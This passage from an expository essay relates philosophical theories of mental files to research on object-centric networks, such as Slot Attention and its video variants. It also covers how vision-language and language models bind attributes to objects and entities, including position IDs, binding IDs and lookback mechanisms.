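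Recanati replies that the information needs to be in the same file only at the moment of inference. Goodman and Gray point out that a file's persistence over time then has no role in explaining why the inference is rational. This weakens the link with vision, because persistence is the feature of object files that experiments show best. Persistence would still matter for explaining how people keep a belief from one day to the next, which was Perry's original concern.

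Goodman and Gray replace the container with *coordination*, a relation between representations that marks them as being about the same thing. They compare the mind to a filing cabinet in which swapping the contents of two drawers would not change what the cabinet represents, because it only matters which cards are together. Coordination can also connect different attitudes, such as a belief and a desire. Someone who believes that Hesperus is visible and wants to see Hesperus can decide to look up without a premise about identity, even though her desire is not an entry in a list of beliefs. Goodman and Gray apply this only to the philosophers' notion of a file and leave object files aside.

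Clarke (2022), in *Mental Filing Systems*, replies that something must cause a thinker to combine information in this way. He uses "file" for whatever has the job of associating a thinker's predicates for one object. A file in this sense is not a representation of the object, so the containment puzzle does not arise. Clarke leaves open how the brain might implement files.

Clarke is right that these inferences must have a cause, but the cause need not be a separate item for each object. Direct links between predicates could produce the same inferences. His account therefore makes the tests of shared storage and joint use in reasoning easy to pass, but experiments would still have to test for a separate token.

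### From vision to a SELF file

Known brain mechanisms realise object files, so someone might argue that a similar mechanism could realise a SELF file, since the SELF file is a file in thought and files in thought are the same kind of thing as object files. Carey and Xu's conclusion is the strongest support for that last claim, but the infants were tracking ducks and balls. The conclusion may not extend to the SELF file, because people don't have to track their own movements to know that their thoughts about themselves concern the same person as before.

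Green and Quilty-Dunn's view offers a better model. If a file has one element that refers to something and separate entries that describe it, replacing the element for "that" with one for "I" would produce the basic structure of a SELF file. But vision would not explain how the new element refers to the thinker. On Block's view, the argument should begin with working memory, which supplies most of the evidence for separable entries anyway.

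Echeverri's icons are less promising. A picture of a person's body shows it as one object among others, and Kaplan's man sees himself clearly in the mirror without realising that he is looking at himself. If Murez, Smortchkova and Strickland are right, evidence about object files cannot replace direct evidence about the SELF file. The comparison with vision matters least on Clarke's account. A system would have a SELF file if something in it associated information about the system and led it to use that information together, whether or not the mechanism resembled anything in vision. For it to be a file on oneself as oneself, the information would also have to guide action the way the thought "my pants are on fire" does.

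## Slot Attention and the grouping of objects in vision networks

Engineers can build something like object files into a neural network, or the network can learn to group an object's features without them. Most networks in 2020 seemed to have neither object files nor a learned way to group features. Klaus Greff, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* that this was why networks generalised so much less well than people. Because a network's design and weights largely determine where information goes, and neither changes after training, the network has no flexible way to combine red with an apple in one picture and with a pear in the next.

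They divided the binding problem into three parts. *Segregation* means dividing the raw input into things, *representation* means keeping information about each thing separate inside the network, and *composition* means using them to draw new conclusions. A program that perfectly outlined every object in a picture would have solved only segregation.

### How Slot Attention works

In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced slot attention, which became the standard built-in mechanism for grouping objects. It uses a small set of vectors called *slots*, each of which can come to describe one object in an image. They compare slots to the object files of Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs because all slots have the same format and any slot can describe any object. In earlier "capsule" networks, by contrast, each capsule specialised in one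 type of object.

An ordinary vision network first turns the image into feature vectors x₁ to x_N, one for each small patch, and adds information about where the patch is. Slot Attention then works as follows:

1. Draw a starting vector for each slot at random from a bell-shaped distribution. Training sets the distribution's mean and spread, which are the same for all slots.
2. Compare every patch i with every slot j. Learned matrices turn the patch into a key and the slot into a query of length D, and their match is Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D.
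3. Divide each patch among the slots with a softmax, which turns the matches into shares that sum to one: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where l runs over the slots.
4. For each slot, take the mean of the patches' values, weighted by the slot's shares: uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ.
5. Update the slot with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small learned network that mixes the slot's old contents with the new mean. A further small network can then refine the result.
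6. Return to step 2. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training.

Step 3 is the main difference from transformer attention, where the weights for each query sum to one across the positions it draws on. In Slot Attention, the shares of each patch sum to one across the slots, so no patch can drop out altogether. Slots compete in the sense that one can gain a larger share of a patch only if the others lose some of theirs.

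The slots also share all their learned weights, so only their starting vectors distinguish them. Two slots that started with the same vector would remain identical through every round. If two slots exchanged starting vectors, they would end up with each other's contents, so a slot's number has no significance in itself.

The network can be trained without object labels. A decoder turns each slot into a partial picture with a mask showing where it applies, and then combines the partial pictures. Training reduces the difference between the combined picture and the original. The slots are too small to copy the full image, and the decoder's design encourages each one to reconstruct a single region.

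### One round by hand

Suppose an image has three patches. A red ball covers the first two, with the second in shade, and a blue block covers the third. A single number describes each patch, positive for red and negative for blue, so D is 1 and dividing by √D has no effect. To keep the arithmetic short, the keys, queries and values are the raw numbers, and each slot is set to its new mean without passing it through a GRU. Slot A starts at 0.5 and slot B at −0.5.

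| Patch | Feature | Match with A | Match with B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, bright red | 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2, dull red | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3, blue | −2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

A's share of the first patch, for example, is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) = 0.88. Its new value is

(0.88 × 2 + 0.73 × 1 + 0.12 × (−2)) / (0.88 + 0.73 + 0.12) = 1.3

and the same calculation for B gives −1.0. In the second round, A's share of the dull red patch rises from 73% to 91%, and each slot has 99% of the patch that matches it best. The new values are 1.5 and −1.7. A has reached the average of the two red patches, and B is approaching the blue one.

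### From toy scenes to realistic ones

Locatello and colleagues scored the masks, excluding the background, with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how well two ways of dividing an image agree. Chance scores 0% and a perfect match 100%. Slot Attention scored 98.8% on rendered scenes of up to six simple solids, 91.3% on flat coloured shapes and 99.5% on Tetris-like blocks. The last figure excludes one of five runs, in which the network cut the images into stripes. A version that replaced the competition with an ordinary network and a fixed order of slots scored 60.4%, 60.3% and 25.1% on the same three datasets.

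The network scored 98.5% on greyscale versions, so it did not depend on colour to separate the solids. It scored only 69.4% on white shapes on a black background. After training on scenes of up to six objects, it also did well on scenes of up to ten when given more slots, and it learned to leave unneeded slots empty apart from some background.

These scenes were artificial, and Locatello and colleagues expected trouble with complicated textures and backgrounds. A later system called DINOSAUR made progress on real photographs by changing what the slots have to reconstruct. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) explains that DINOSAUR's slots reconstruct the features that DINO, a pretrained vision transformer, computes from the image, rather than the image itself.

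Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, compared slot methods with segmentation models, which learn from images where the objects are already outlined. On crowded scenes of 11 to 23 scanned objects, the best slot methods reached an ARI of 71.1%, and one of them had trained on scenes of the same kind. HQES, a segmentation model that had not trained on such scenes, reached 87.2%. HQES led by more, 63.8% to 29.9%, on a measure of how closely the masks fit the objects.

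Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that separating objects is largely solved and that researchers should ask what it is useful for. They cut out each object, encoded it alone and classified the one in the foreground. On one set of images with misleading backgrounds, accuracy was 78.5% with the HQES outlines and 71.5% with the slot method's outlines, although picking the right object out of all the outlines remained difficult. These results are strong evidence against using slots just to find objects, but weaker evidence against using them as object files, because an outline stores nothing about the object inside it and isn't linked to the outline in the next frame.

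### Slots in video

SAVi, a system for video, starts each frame with the slots from the previous frame. A learned predictor adjusts them for expected changes, and Slot Attention corrects them against the new image. The slot that described a ball matches the ball's new patches best, so it usually receives them again. SlotContrast, a more recent system, strengthens this continuity in training by making each slot resemble its own previous state more than it resembles any other slot.

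The continuity tends to break when something hides the object. *TSA* (Nguyen, Tran et al., 2026) gives the example of a kayaker who disappears behind a capsized kayak. The kayaker's slot has to take its update from something visible, so it starts to describe the hull. When the kayaker reappears, the slot no longer matches, and another slot takes over.

Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) point out in *iSEE* that the weighted mean in step 4 makes this worse. In the example above, suppose A has settled at 1.5 and B at −2 when the ball rolls in front of the block, changing the patch values to 2, 1 and 1. B matches all three patches badly, so its shares add up to only 0.06. But step 4 divides by that sum, which restores the update to full strength, and B jumps from −2 to 1.0. B now represents the ball, as A does, instead of the blue block. The GRU in a real system may reduce the jump, but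 the error can still build up over a long occlusion.

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is a learned score α between 0 and 1 that estimates whether a slot's object is in view. The new state of the slot is

α × (updated state) + (1 − α) × (previous state)

With α at 0.05, B would move only from −2 to −1.85. The same score also reduces how much the slot contributes to the reconstructed image, because otherwise training would push the network to use the hidden object's slot to help reconstruct visible things.

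Paudel and colleagues' system, iSEE, splits each slot into 60 numbers for appearance and 4 for position. It divides the attention a slot receives by the most that slot has received earlier in the video. When this ratio drops, the system freezes the appearance while a separate component, the walker, keeps updating the position. If a cone covers a ball and slides away with it, the walker should follow the cone. The walker learns only from where objects reappear, without any labels.

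They tested iSEE on rendered scenes in which cones cover a target and sometimes carry it away. The object returned to its previous slot after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for SlotContrast. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) takes a similar approach, giving each slot a separate identity state. On 53 videos in which an object disappears completely and comes back, its ARI over whole videos was 71.3%, compared with 47.4% for SlotContrast. But RandSF.Q, which has better predictions from frame to frame and still updates every slot every time, reached 69.1%, so most of the gain on these videos did not require a protected record of each object.

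iSEE matches a patch to a slot by adding a score for appearance to a score for position. Hollingworth and Franconeri found that the effects of colour and position on people's responses were also roughly additive. The likeness may be a coincidence, since addition is the simplest way to combine two scores. The tunnel effect would make a better comparison, because a system that worked like human vision would keep the same slot for the ball and the cup.

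### Grouping in networks without slots

A vision transformer has no slots, only an activation for each patch. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) asked whether these activations encode which patches belong together. They trained probes to estimate from the activations of two patches in a photograph the probability that both show the same object.

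A linear probe on a pair of patches scores each patch and adds the two scores. Suppose that patches of a dog score d and patches of a chair score c. Two dog patches then total 2d, two chair patches total 2c, and a mixed pair totals d + c. The mixed total is always halfway between the other two, so the probe cannot score the mixed pair lower than both matching pairs. A quadratic probe does not have this limitation because it multiplies features of one patch by features of the other. Attention also multiplies pairs of activations, so a later layer could in principle use whatever a quadratic probe can read.

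Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Network | What it learned to do | Best accuracy of the quadratic probe |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give matching outputs for different views of an image | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | Name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% |
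| MAE | Fill in missing patches | 76.3% |

The differences indicate that grouping depends on what a network learns to do and that the design alone does not guarantee it. The best result closes only about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

A probe could do fairly well by recognising only the category of each patch, since a dog patch and a chair patch can't belong to the same object. To check this, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe could separate the identical cars. In later layers, the probe increasingly treated all the cars as one object, and information about position faded.

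Li and colleagues then took the part of one layer's activations that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image. Accuracy at outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, but they retrained the component that draws the outlines, so this result measures how much information was left rather than what the network itself uses. Shuffling also raised the network's error on its original training task from 0.618 to 0.675, which is better evidence that the network uses this information. Attention between patches correlated only weakly with the same-object signal, at about 0.2. Li and colleagues say they have not shown that binding improves performance on other tasks.

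*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the further apart two patches of an object are, the less likely the probe is to group them, until the probability levels off above zero. This held for DINO and CLIP, for two sets of photographs and for three kinds of probe. The signal is therefore weaker for large objects, and it separates two objects of the same kind less reliably than two of different kinds. These networks seem to encode which nearby patches belong together more than which whole object each patch belongs to. A chain of neighbouring patches could still connect the two ends of a large object, such as a train, but only if something in the network followed the chain.

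### Binding errors in models that read images

*Vision-language models* take images and text and reply in text. If such a model represents features without tracking which object has which, it should make particular mistakes. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) looked for these mistakes in GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

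In one task, the models had to report whether an image contained a target. When the target was a green circle among red circles, they were always right, even with 50 other objects. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so that only the combination of color and shape distinguished it, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. People can find such a target, but they take longer as the display gets fuller, and they make more mistakes if they have to answer quickly.

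In another task, the models listed the objects in a scene. Campbell and colleagues counted the sets of three objects that could lead to a false combination, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which might lead a model to report a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes with more of these sets. In a third task, the models counted up to about five objects well, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond that. They counted most accurately when all the objects had different colours and shapes, which suggests that the number of objects was not the only difficulty.

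*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors to attention in Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller open model. The model's activations for two objects were moderately similar when the objects shared either colour or shape, as expected if it represented each feature separately. When the model searched for a target, it attended mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target.

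### Position as an index

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how a related model, Qwen2-VL-7B, gets combinations of features right when it succeeds. They showed it several coloured shapes and had it complete a caption that described all but one. Around layer 19, the activation at the last word encoded the remaining object's position. A few layers later, it encoded the object's colour and shape. The model seemed to work out the position first and then use it to look up the features. Assouel and colleagues call the code for the position a *position ID*.

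They tested this with an intervention on images of four objects in a square. Attention selects a patch by its key, so they averaged the difference between the keys at two places, A and B, over many images. Because the objects varied from image to image, this average mostly reflected the places. They added it to the keys of the patches at A and subtracted it from those at B. When they then asked for the colour of the shape at A, the model gave the colour of the object at B. The intervention was 93% to 99% effective in the layers that retrieve features and much less effective in earlier ones.

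Position IDs also help to explain the model's errors, because they were weaker in images whose objects shared many features. With sixteen objects, the model completed 79% of captions correctly when the objects were varied but 59% when they were similar. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the activation at the last word with an average from the varied images for the same position, and accuracy on the similar images rose to 70%. Weaker position IDs therefore account for about half of the drop in accuracy.

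Position IDs have been compared to Pylyshyn's visual indexes, but a visual index does not encode location and stays attached to its object when the object moves. A position ID is more like the marked places in Ayare and Srivastava's model of tracking.

A model can also write the index out as text. Molmo, another open model, learned to write each object's coordinates before giving a count. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that its internal attention moved from object to object along with the coordinates, although nobody had trained it to. When they replaced the attention for one object with the attention for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. When they used the attention for an earlier object instead, the model did not start again from there, so it must have kept some record of its progress.

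They also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to count the objects in images containing six to ten, one with coordinates and the other with only the answer. On images of 11 to 15 objects, the version with coordinates still counted well, while the other's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts.

### How newer models do

By mid-2026, the strongest models had largely overcome the visual search errors that models made in 2024. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models whether an image contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right half the time, no better than guessing, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens of reasoning for each added letter, as if it were checking the letters one by one. Claude typically wrote only about five tokens in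 total, so written reasoning can't fully explain the improvement.

Both models also counted up to four Ts among as many as 32 letters with at least 96% accuracy. The older models' limit on counting appeared at six or more objects, so this result does not show that these two have overcome it. When every bar in an image was vertical, Claude reported a tilted one about half the time. This is not a binding error, because the task involves only one feature.

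Lightweight models still had difficulty in 2025. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave the same displays to 1,250 people and to three small Google models accessed in August 2025. The models' error rates reached 40% to 50% in large displays where the target shared features with several kinds of other object. Conditions that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too (their error rates had a correlation of 0.82). This similarity may come from the pictures rather than a shared mechanism, especially since the models tended to give the same answer, "present" or "absent", regardless of the display.

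Following identical objects is a different skill. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) tested models on videos of objects that swap places, like the cups in the street game. With two objects, a viewer only needs to know whether the number of swaps was odd or even, yet the models did not do significantly better than chance. They also performed at about chance with three and four objects, answering correctly about a third and a quarter of the time. Some older test videos made the task look easier because the cups were transparent or differed from one another.

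### A slot in one image and a file that lasts

Within a single image, a slot has the *shared storage* of an object file. Locatello and colleagues also trained a classifier to read an object's properties from its slot, and counted an answer as correct only if the shape, material, colour and size were all right. The evidence that a slot is a *separate token* is weaker. Two identical cubes can each have a slot, but only because the patch features include position, and a slot in a still image has no identity beyond its current contents. Slots also lack *persistence*, because the model starts from new random vectors for each image.

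In video, a slot's number serves as a simple token. Slot 4 remains slot 4 as the values in it change, because the network's design fixes the numbering whatever the slot describes. But the slot may not remain a file on the same object. SlotContrast usually fails to keep a slot on the same object after an occlusion, whereas iSEE usually succeeds, at least in rendered scenes.

*Reference by relation* is harder to judge. A slot gets its information from particular patches, but it receives those patches because they match its existing contents. An experimenter could change a slot's stored colour from red to blue between two frames. If the slot stayed with the red ball and corrected its colour, the false entry would be like the wrong hometown on the teacher's card. If it moved to a blue block instead, its contents would be determining which object it represents. The first outcome should be more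 likely in iSEE, because its separate position numbers would still favour the ball.

The same-object signal in vision transformers is closer to the "filing without files" that Goodman and Gray describe, because it relates pairs of patches and has no item for the whole object. Position IDs are more like separate tokens, since Assouel and colleagues could move one from object to object without changing the features. However, they asked only about colour, so the experiment does not show that shape, size and colour all depend on the same index. An index based on location also goes out of date when the object moves. This could explain the shell-game failures, though they could equally occur because the models see too few frames of the video.

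Searching for a red T is a simple case of *joint use in reasoning*, because the model has to combine "this is red" with "this is a T". A model that reports a yellow X after seeing a yellow triangle and a green X has combined facts about two objects as if they were about one. The best models of 2026 rarely make this mistake in displays of letters, but they might succeed by detecting red Ts directly, without storing the two facts separately. A harder test would give the colour in the image and another property in the text, so that the model couldn't get both from the image alone.

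## How language models attach attributes to entities

A position ID identifies an object in an image by its place. People in a text often have no stated place, yet a language model must track which attributes belong to which person. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this with short texts about *entities*, such as people, and their *attributes*, such as the countries they live in. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok".

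The model learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, and its weights contain that fact. But which person is paired with which country changes from one text to the next, so the model has to represent these pairings in its activations.

### The binding-ID hypothesis

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair a label, a *binding ID*, that does not depend on who the person is or which country it is. Alice and France get ID 0, and Bob and Thailand get ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the attribute that has the same ID as Bob. In its simplest form, the hypothesis treats each activation as a sum:

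activation at an entity = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at an attribute = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) represents the entity, f_A(a) represents the attribute, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) both represent ID number k. These last two vectors can differ as long as the model can match them.

The hypothesis makes two predictions. *Factorizability* means each activation contains its own part of the information, so a researcher can replace one part and leave the rest intact. Suppose the first person in another text lives in Italy. If the activation at "Italy" replaces the one at "France", the model should place Alice in Rome and still place Bob in Bangkok, because "Italy" and "France" both have ID 0. *Position independence* means the model matches IDs regardless of where the words are. If the activations at "France" and "Thailand" swap positions but keep their IDs, the model should still place Alice in Paris.

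Both predictions held in a version of Meta's LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both a person and a country, the model connected the new person with the new country. When asked about the removed person, it gave all the countries roughly equal probability. To test position independence, they changed the position signal the model uses to compute attention. Swapping the people's positions made almost no difference, and swapping the countries' positions had only a small effect. That effect favoured the later country whoever the question was about, so it looks like a general bias towards recent words.

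### Changing only the ID

A stronger test changes the ID and leaves the person and the country alone. Nobody can read b_A(0) directly from an activation, but a researcher can estimate the difference between two IDs. The average activation at the second country in many texts, minus the average at the first, is approximately

Δ = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

because the countries vary from text to text and cancel out. The researcher then adds Δ to the activation at "France" and subtracts it from the one at "Thailand".

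| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice + ID 0 | Alice + ID 0 |
| France | France + ID 0 | France + ID 1 |
| Bob | Bob + ID 1 | Bob + ID 1 |
| Thailand | Thailand + ID 1 | Thailand + ID 0 |

A question about Alice now leads the model to the attribute with ID 0, which is Thailand, and it answers "Bangkok".

The change reduced the model's accuracy from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Swapping the people's IDs instead had nearly the same effect. Swapping both the people's and the countries' IDs should restore the original pairs, and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing, so the effect depends on the direction of Δ and not on its size.

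The model also seems to use much the same set of IDs for people, fruit and shapes. When Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the IDs of three people, the model could only guess each person's country, which gives the right answer a third of the time. They then substituted differences measured in other texts. Differences from texts about people and the fruit they like restored accuracy to 80%, and differences from texts about coloured shapes restored it to 71%, compared with 88% for the original differences. The IDs lie in a continuous space, and the model confuses two entities if their IDs are too close together.

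Models can also link attributes to entities without binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task that assigned letters to the options "Positive" and "Negative", a related model stored each letter and its option together at the end of the option, with no separate ID to swap.

Transformers learn binding IDs during training, whereas engineers built slots into Slot Attention. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out how such codes arise. The main task was completing patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary words. With a vocabulary of 100 words, swapping the network's internal code for A and B changed the answer 5% of the time after training on two patterns and 95% after training on ten. Varied data also encouraged binding IDs in a second task with entities and attributes, and a sign of them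 appeared even in networks without attention.

### A code for the order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt numbered the IDs for convenience, but Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the model's own code resembles a numbering. They used texts that put seven objects in seven lettered boxes, then asked what one box contained. In the middle layers of Llama 2, the activations at the box's letter in the question lay along a line in the order in which the text had mentioned the boxes. Dai and colleagues called this code an *ordering ID*.

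Pushing the activation along the line changed the model's answer. In one text, Box Z held coffee, and the boxes listed after it held, in order, a stone, a map, a coat and three more objects. When Dai and colleagues moved the activation for Box Z by one step, the model answered that the box held the stone, and at two steps it answered with the map. Three steps gave the map again instead of the coat, but four gave the fifth object in the list. Adding filler words at the start of the text moved every box to a later position but hardly affected the code, so the code records a box's place in the list and not the number of words before it.

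They then rewrote the texts so that the objects were no longer in the boxes, and an apple, a bell and two boxes lay in various places. The order code was almost as strong as before. It therefore mainly reflects when the text mentioned something, and it can connect a box with its contents only because the first box goes with the first object, the second with the second, and so on.

Later work has often found similar codes, and *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on them as a common finding.

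### When order is not enough

Most of this evidence came from short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of up to twenty pairs and found that order alone could not explain the answers. They designed pairs of texts in which different methods of retrieval would lead to different answers:

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
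|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Text 2 | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on text 2, saved the activation at the last word of the input, and inserted it while the model processed text 1. The new answer depends on what the activation contains:

- If it contains Ann's place in the list, the model answers "jam", because jam is in the second pair of text 1. This is the *positional* mechanism.
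- If it contains the name Ann, the model answers "ale", which Ann loves in text 1. This is the *lexical* mechanism.
- If it contains a pointer to pie, the model answers "pie". This is the *reflexive* mechanism.

Language models need the reflexive mechanism because information in them passes only from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea. To answer who loves tea, the model has to start from "tea", retrieve a pointer to "Tim", and follow it back. To check that the activation contained a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a version of text 2 whose answer, cod, did not appear in text 1. Inserting the activation from the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to lead to in text 1. Inserting the activation from the next layer did, because by then the model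 had retrieved the word itself.

In lists of twenty, the positional mechanism was reliable at the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring pairs. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence there. A simple formula for the model's preference for answer i captures the mixture:

Yᵢ = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r]

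The first term is a bell curve centred on position p, and it is wider when p is in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favour a single answer, l or r. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all twenty answers as equally likely.

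The order and lexical codes also seem to be separate, since *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a different set of directions for each in the queries and keys that attention compares.

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested whether models could recall one entity's task from a list of entities with tasks. Among models with up to 3 billion parameters, the number of entity-task pairs at which recall fell halfway to chance grew roughly as the 0.82 power of model size. But size was not the only factor. In a broader test, five Pythia models reached a similar point at between three and six pairs, although the largest had 29 times as many parameters as the smallest. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the test's maximum of 24 pairs. Recall declined gradually as the lists grew, which does not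 suggest that models have a fixed stock of IDs that runs out.

### Lookups in stories about beliefs

Ordering IDs also help models answer harder questions, such as what a character in a story believes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-70B on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to answer what one of them believes a certain container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character could not know.

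They found that the model repeatedly uses a process they call a *lookback*. It places two copies of an ID at different words. The copy at the earlier word serves as an *address*, next to some information that may be useful later, the *payload*. The copy at the later word serves as a *pointer*. When attention matches the pointer with the address, it brings the payload forward. A question about Carla's container involves two lookbacks:

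1. By the middle layers, the activations for each character and container include an ordering ID.
2. The model copies these IDs to the word for the drink, which has an ordering ID of its own.
3. At the end of the question, the model matches the IDs for Carla and her container with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's ordering ID.
4. A second lookback uses the drink's ID to retrieve the word "coffee".

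An activation swap provides the best evidence that the model retrieves an ID before it retrieves a word. Prakash and colleagues wrote another version of the story in which Carla came first and poured tea. They then copied the activation at the end of the question about Carla from this version into the original run. When they copied it from after layer 56, the model answered "tea", the right answer in the new version. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong in both versions. The activation at those layers carried over the information that the answer was the first drink, which in the original story was Bob's beer. It contained an ID that led to a drink but did not encode which drink, much as Pylyshyn's index gives access to an object without describing it.

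If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model appears to create another ID for that sentence and use it to look up information about Carla when the question is about Bob. Prakash and colleagues are less certain about what this lookback retrieves, because their stories have only two characters.

### A grid of entities and relations

An object file should be able to hold more than one fact, but most of these texts gave each entity a single attribute. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts that gave each entity several. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. A single number for each entity cannot distinguish Jose's birthplace from his home.

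They trained a linear probe on the activations at the attributes in two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. It could read two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. Plotted along the two main directions, the attributes formed a grid:

| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

They then moved the activation at "Berlin" to many points on the plane and asked the model where Jose lives, indicating the relation only by the example of Sean and Perm. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the activation was in the cell for entity 2 and relation 2, and it fell as the activation moved away. Distorting activations along the directions of the grid made the model much less accurate, but distorting them along random directions had little effect.

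The model appears to get the entity number and the relation number from different parts of the question. When Dai and colleagues shifted the relation number at "Perm" in the example question, the model moved towards the queried person's attribute under another relation. When they shifted the entity number at "Jose", it moved towards another entity's attribute.

The relation number reflects meaning as well as order. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar codes, while the code for "hates being" was further away. The grid's position in activation space also varies with subject matter, so a probe trained on texts about one topic needed a correction before it worked well on another.

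### Separate codes for the current and the previous entity

All these mechanisms go back to the words where the text introduced something. In *Slot Machines* (April 2026), Bogdan and Lindsey asked whether the activation at a single word can contain information about two entities at once. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 texts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implied one of fifteen traits, such as bravery or patience, without naming it. At the end of every sentence, they used a probe to predict the traits of all the characters so far.

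An ordinary probe has one set of weights, so it can detect "brave" only if every activation encodes bravery in the same way. Bogdan and Lindsey suspected that "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" might have different codes. They trained a probe with four sets of weights, W₁ to W₄, which they call slots. (These are ways of reading an activation, unlike the containers in Slot Attention.) For character e, the probe computes

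prediction = softmax(α₁W₁h + α₂W₂h + α₃W₃h + α₄W₄h)

where h is the activation and the α's are shares that add up to one. The probe works out the shares from h with a further set of weights for each character. On a sentence about Bob, it can therefore use one readout to predict Bob's trait and another to predict the trait of Alice, who came before him. Nobody told the probe what any readout should do.

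With one readout, the probe was right 29.7% of the time, averaged over all characters and sentences, compared with about 7% for guessing. A second readout raised this to 47%, and four reached 56.3%. One readout specialised in the current character, whose trait it predicted almost perfectly, and another in the previous character. The two readouts' weights were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. Traits of earlier characters faded, except for the first character's, which remained readable. The same two codes appeared in conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and the result was the same when they described themselves.

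A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Bogdan and Lindsey intervened on the activations while the model answered questions about short lists of characters. One question was who came after Alice. In the original list, Bob follows Alice and David follows Carol. In a second list, Alice and Carol have traded places, so David follows Alice. Bob and David are in the same positions in both lists, but the character before each is different. Replacing the activations at Bob's and David's sentences with those from the second list shifted the model from "Bob" towards "David". Replacing only the keys had more effect than replacing only the values, as expected if attention looks up the character whose predecessor is Alice.

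The previous-entity code also helps the model detect conflicting traits. In a list where Alice is tall and Bob is cool, the researchers changed the activation at "cool" so that it encoded the previous character as uncool. The model then became more likely to answer that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits.

Simple factual questions gave a different result. The researchers replaced activations to give Alice a new trait, tallness, then asked the model whether anyone in the list was tall. Replacing the activations at Alice's sentence made the model more likely to answer "yes". Replacing those at Bob's sentence, where the previous-entity code should also record that Alice is tall, had virtually no effect. The same was true when the model had to name the tall character.

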